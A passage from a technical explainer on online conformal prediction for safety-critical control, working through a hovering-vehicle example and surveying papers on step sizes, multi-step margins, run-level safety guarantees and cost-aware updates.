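The argument holds whatever the source of the errors. Even if an adversary who knew the margin chose each error, the share of misses would still approach α. For the hovering vehicle, with η = 0.02 and errors of at most 1 m/s, the number of misses in an hour is within 51 of 18,000.

A useless rule can meet the same target. If the margin is B on nine steps out of ten and negative on the tenth, it misses on exactly 10 percent of steps, whatever the data. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani use a long-run target because, without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for each moment would require infinitely wide intervals. The two-worlds argument leads to the same conclusion.

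### Twenty-eight misses in a row

Suppose the vehicle's filter assumes d ≥ −q and gets q from this rule. The vehicle hovers at 10 cm with q = 0.1 when the push drops to −0.6 m/s. Without noise, every step counts as a miss until q reaches 0.6.

| Step size η | Misses in a row | Duration | Lowest value of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28 | 0.56 s | About −0.04 m |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.24 s | About 0.03 m |

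The vehicle hits the floor after about 0.22 seconds with the smaller step and narrowly avoids it with the larger one. The long-run miss rate can meet its target in both cases, because the run of 28 misses adds only about 25 to the 18,000 expected in an hour, which raises the rate from 10 to 10.01 percent.

A run of misses has a maximum length, unlike the delay of a statistical test. With η = 0.02 and errors of at most 1 m/s, the run cannot exceed 56 steps, or 1.1 seconds. A designer can therefore add height to cover it, as with a detection delay. About 5 cm more would have saved the vehicle in the first row. But calculating this height requires a cap on the size of the drop, and the conformal guarantee does not provide one.

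The starting margin of 0.1 was also favourable. In still air without noise, every reading falls within the margin, so the margin shrinks to zero within a second. The vehicle then settles less than a centimetre above the floor, and a drop to −0.6 makes it hit the floor before the next reading.

Noise keeps the margin wider. If the errors are raw sensor readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the margin settles near 0.64 m/s, where one reading in ten is a miss. The vehicle survives the drop, but it rests at 64 cm, higher than with a filter that assumes d ≥ −0.6 from the start. Averaging the last 25 readings would lower the margin to about 0.13 m/s, but the average takes half a second to reflect the whole drop.

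### The choice of step size

A large step makes the margin respond faster to a change, but also makes it fluctuate when nothing has changed. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step, the probability of covering the next value repeatedly returns to, or arbitrarily close to, both 0 and 100 percent, even when the data always come from the same distribution.

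Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, explain why tight control of the average causes such errors. Even if the margin were exactly right at every step, the number of misses would vary by chance. Over an hour of the vehicle's flight, the standard deviation would be about 127 misses, but the rule with η = 0.02 keeps the count within 51 of its target. To do so, it must sometimes set the margin too wide or too narrow.

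Gui and colleagues prove that this drawback is avoidable if the permitted deviation in the miss rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T. With a constant step, the bound on the deviation shrinks like 1/T.

Steps that shrink over time stabilise the margin, but they slow the response to a later change. If the step is t^(−0.6) after t readings, it falls to 0.0007 after an hour, and the vehicle's margin then needs about 790 misses, or 16 seconds, to grow from 0.1 to 0.6. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates suggest increasing the step again after detecting a shift, and the long-run guarantee still holds if this happens rarely enough. The controller then has to wait for an alarm, which the vehicle's CUSUM test raises after 0.34 seconds on average.

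A method can also recover faster without having a stronger guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the program calculates past errors but keeps the update rule, so it has the same long-run guarantee as the slower original. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves bounds for shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift to be known. These bounds apply to averages over a period, so they still allow a run of misses at its start.

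Another option is to predict the errors. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani tested this on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a target miss rate of 20 percent. In ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the original forecast intervals missed eight times, compared with three for a version that also learned from errors in other states. But a vehicle whose motor fails has no comparable source of warning.

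### Errors that the sensors cannot measure directly

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) combines adaptive margins with barrier functions. The paper describes its guarantee as high-probability, but the guarantee bounds an average probability over the steps the controller plans ahead. With a target miss rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and ten planned steps, the formula guarantees an average probability of only 60 percent.

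The hovering vehicle's sensor measures the push d at every step. Many other machines measure position and speed but not acceleration, so their controllers cannot observe the model's error at a single instant. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses this problem for controllers that adapt a model during operation and plan several steps ahead. Let d(t) be the adapted model's error at time t, including any outside disturbance. The method has three parts.

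*The integral score.* The program looks back over a period as long as the planning horizon, T_p. For every stretch from τ₁ to τ₂ in this period, it compares the actual change in the state with the change that the model predicts, and it takes the largest difference:

S = max ‖x(τ₂) − x(τ₁) − ∫ f_model dt‖

This score equals the largest accumulated effect of d over any time interval. For example, a constant error of 0.6 m/s over half a second gives a score of 0.3 m.

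A margin has to cover the whole planning horizon, so the program can't score it until the horizon has passed. If the horizon has ten steps, the program keeps ten staggered thresholds and updates each one every ten steps with the usual rule.

*The conversion to a margin.* A threshold q limits the accumulated error, but the controller needs a limit on d itself. Cherenson and Panagou assume that d changes by at most L per second. An error that peaks at D then cannot vanish at once, so its accumulated effect is at least D²/(2L), provided the horizon is long enough for the error to fall to zero. If the accumulated effect is at most q, the peak is at most

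√(2Lq)

For larger thresholds, where the horizon is too short for this, the limit is q/T_p + LT_p/2.

They prove that, in the long run, the probability that the system stays in the safe set throughout the next horizon is at least 1 − α, averaged over all the times at which the controller plans. As in the theorem by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, the designer may increase the step size after sudden shifts, if this happens rarely enough.

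### What the multi-step guarantee assumes

As with the disturbance observer, no finite L covers an instantaneous jump, and a very fast change makes the margin impractically large. With a horizon of half a second and a threshold of q = 0.05 m, the vehicle's margin is 0.10 m/s if the push falls by 0.6 m/s over ten minutes. If the same fall takes 0.02 seconds, the margin is 1.7 m/s, more than the motor can offset. Cherenson and Panagou plan to relax the assumption of a finite L in future work.

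They also assume that the controller always has an input that keeps the system safe for any error within the margin, whatever margin the method produces. No input can keep the vehicle in the safe set once it has hit the floor, so the assumption already rules out the crash that the designer wants to prevent.

Staggering also slows the response to a change. If the vehicle plans ten steps ahead and each update changes the margin by the same amount as before, every threshold still needs about 28 misses to recover but is updated only once every ten steps, so recovery takes about 5.6 seconds instead of 0.56. Larger updates would shorten the recovery but make the margin more erratic.

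### A quadcopter in changing wind

Cherenson and Panagou simulated a quadcopter that had five seconds to fly 9 m past three spherical obstacles, two of which formed a narrow gap. A neural network learned the effects of wind and drag during the flight. The controller planned ten steps ahead, 20 times a second, and kept a tube of free space around its path. The tube's width depended on the error margin. The margin's target miss rate was 10 percent.

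| Method | Share of time the margin covered the error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New method, network adapts | 98.77% | Flew through the gap |
| New method, network frozen | 94.0% | Tube too wide for the gap |
| Disturbance observer | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

The second row shows the method working as intended. When the model was poor, the margin grew and the quadcopter did not attempt the gap. Calculating the margin took 18 milliseconds on average, well within the 50 milliseconds between control steps.

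The long-run theorem explains little of this success. Each of the ten thresholds receives only about nine updates in five seconds, and with a step of one-tenth of the largest score, a bound based on nine updates allows any miss rate. The simulation also did not test a regime change, because the wind changed smoothly, as a sum of slow waves. Random noise in the simulated force violated the limit on the speed of change, apparently without harm.

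### An average over time is not a probability of staying safe

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) states that adaptive conformal prediction "generally fails to provide probabilistic control guarantees". The paper seeks a guarantee that the system will stay safe throughout a run with a given probability, such as 90 percent. A long-run miss rate does not provide this, and neither does a regret bound.

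They also show that a margin can become invalid without any change in the machine. In their example, the model has the direction of the input's effect backwards. Under a fixed test controller, the system always moves away from the edge of the safe set, and a conformal margin covers the model's error in 90 percent of runs. A safety filter that uses this margin commands a stronger push away from the edge, but because the model has the direction wrong, the push drives the system out of the safe set in every run. The filter has changed which states and inputs occur, so the margin no longer covers the error in any run.

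Their remedy is to recalibrate between runs and enlarge the margin by the most the new controller could increase the error. This gives a probability of safety for the whole next run, but it assumes the machine's dynamics stay fixed.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, measured the difference between the two kinds of guarantee. In a simulated maze, a robot's chance of a miss was supposed to stay at or below 30 percent at every step. The chance exceeded this limit at some point in 65.5 percent of 200 runs with the rule that adjusts q directly, in 99.5 percent with the version by Gibbs and Candès, and in none with the new method.

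The new method starts with a wide margin that the designer knows is safe and tests narrower ones on incoming data. Each candidate starts with a score of 1. In one example, a hit multiplies the score by 1.05 and a miss multiplies it by 0.55. If a candidate's chance of a miss were always 10 percent or more, its score would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. After 62 hits in a row, the score passes 20 and the program certifies the candidate.

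A certificate applies to the risk at the time of the test, so Trakas and colleagues also need a known limit on how much the risk can have risen since then. If the designer sets this limit high enough to cover an unannounced jump at any moment, the robot may never be able to stop using the wide margin.

The methods differed more in their guarantees than in how often the robot violated the barrier condition. It did so on 7.4 percent of steps with the least cautious variant of the new method and on 8.0 percent with the rule that adjusts q. The average margins were almost equal.

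### Where long-run coverage is useful

Long-run coverage suits limits that a machine may break occasionally, such as a limit on an aircraft's turning rate for passenger comfort. Online calibration also corrects a margin that is persistently too narrow, without a model of the cause. Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on daily stock prices with a target coverage of 90 percent. During the 2008 financial crisis, a method with a fixed miss level failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while their method stayed near its target. They averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so 20 misses in a row would have lowered the average by only four percentage points.

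The margin can also help determine when a controller switches to a backup. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a learned safety value like the one in Hamilton–Jacobi analysis. When past predictions of this value have been too optimistic, the filter switches to a learned safe controller earlier. In two simulated navigation tasks, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. But the paper calls the guarantee soft. The filter also measures its errors against the learned value, which may itself be wrong, and it needs early violations as feedback.

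### Counting how bad a miss is

The basic rule responds in the same way to an error just above the margin and to one that causes a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They give every state outside the safe set a cost c between 0 and 1 and replace the miss in the update with

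miss × (1 + βc)

where β sets how strongly the cost counts. A miss that leads to a costly violation then widens the margin further. They prove that the long-run share of violations is at most α and the average cost at most α/β. The proof assumes that the controller always has an admissible input, which in practice requires a backup controller such as emergency braking.

In a standard test called MountainCar, with α = 0.1, the cost-aware version cut violations from 5.98 to 1.53 percent of steps and the average cost by about four-fifths, but task performance fell by about 7 percent. Part of the gain may come from greater caution, since the ordinary version with α = 0.01 had fewer violations (0.89 percent), a lower cost and slightly better task performance than the cost-aware version with α = 0.1.

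In another simulation, the dynamics of an oscillator changed over time. Both versions let the system leave the safe set at first. The cost-aware version brought it back after one violation, while the ordinary version allowed ten in the same period.

This would not save the hovering vehicle, because its first violation is a crash and c is zero until then, so the run of misses is the same as before. A designer could instead make the cost rise as the vehicle nears the floor, for example from 0 at a height of 10 cm to 1 at the floor. If we then apply the cost-aware update directly to q with β = 5, the step of 0.02 leads to 9 misses instead of 28, and without noise the vehicle stays more than 3 cm above the floor.
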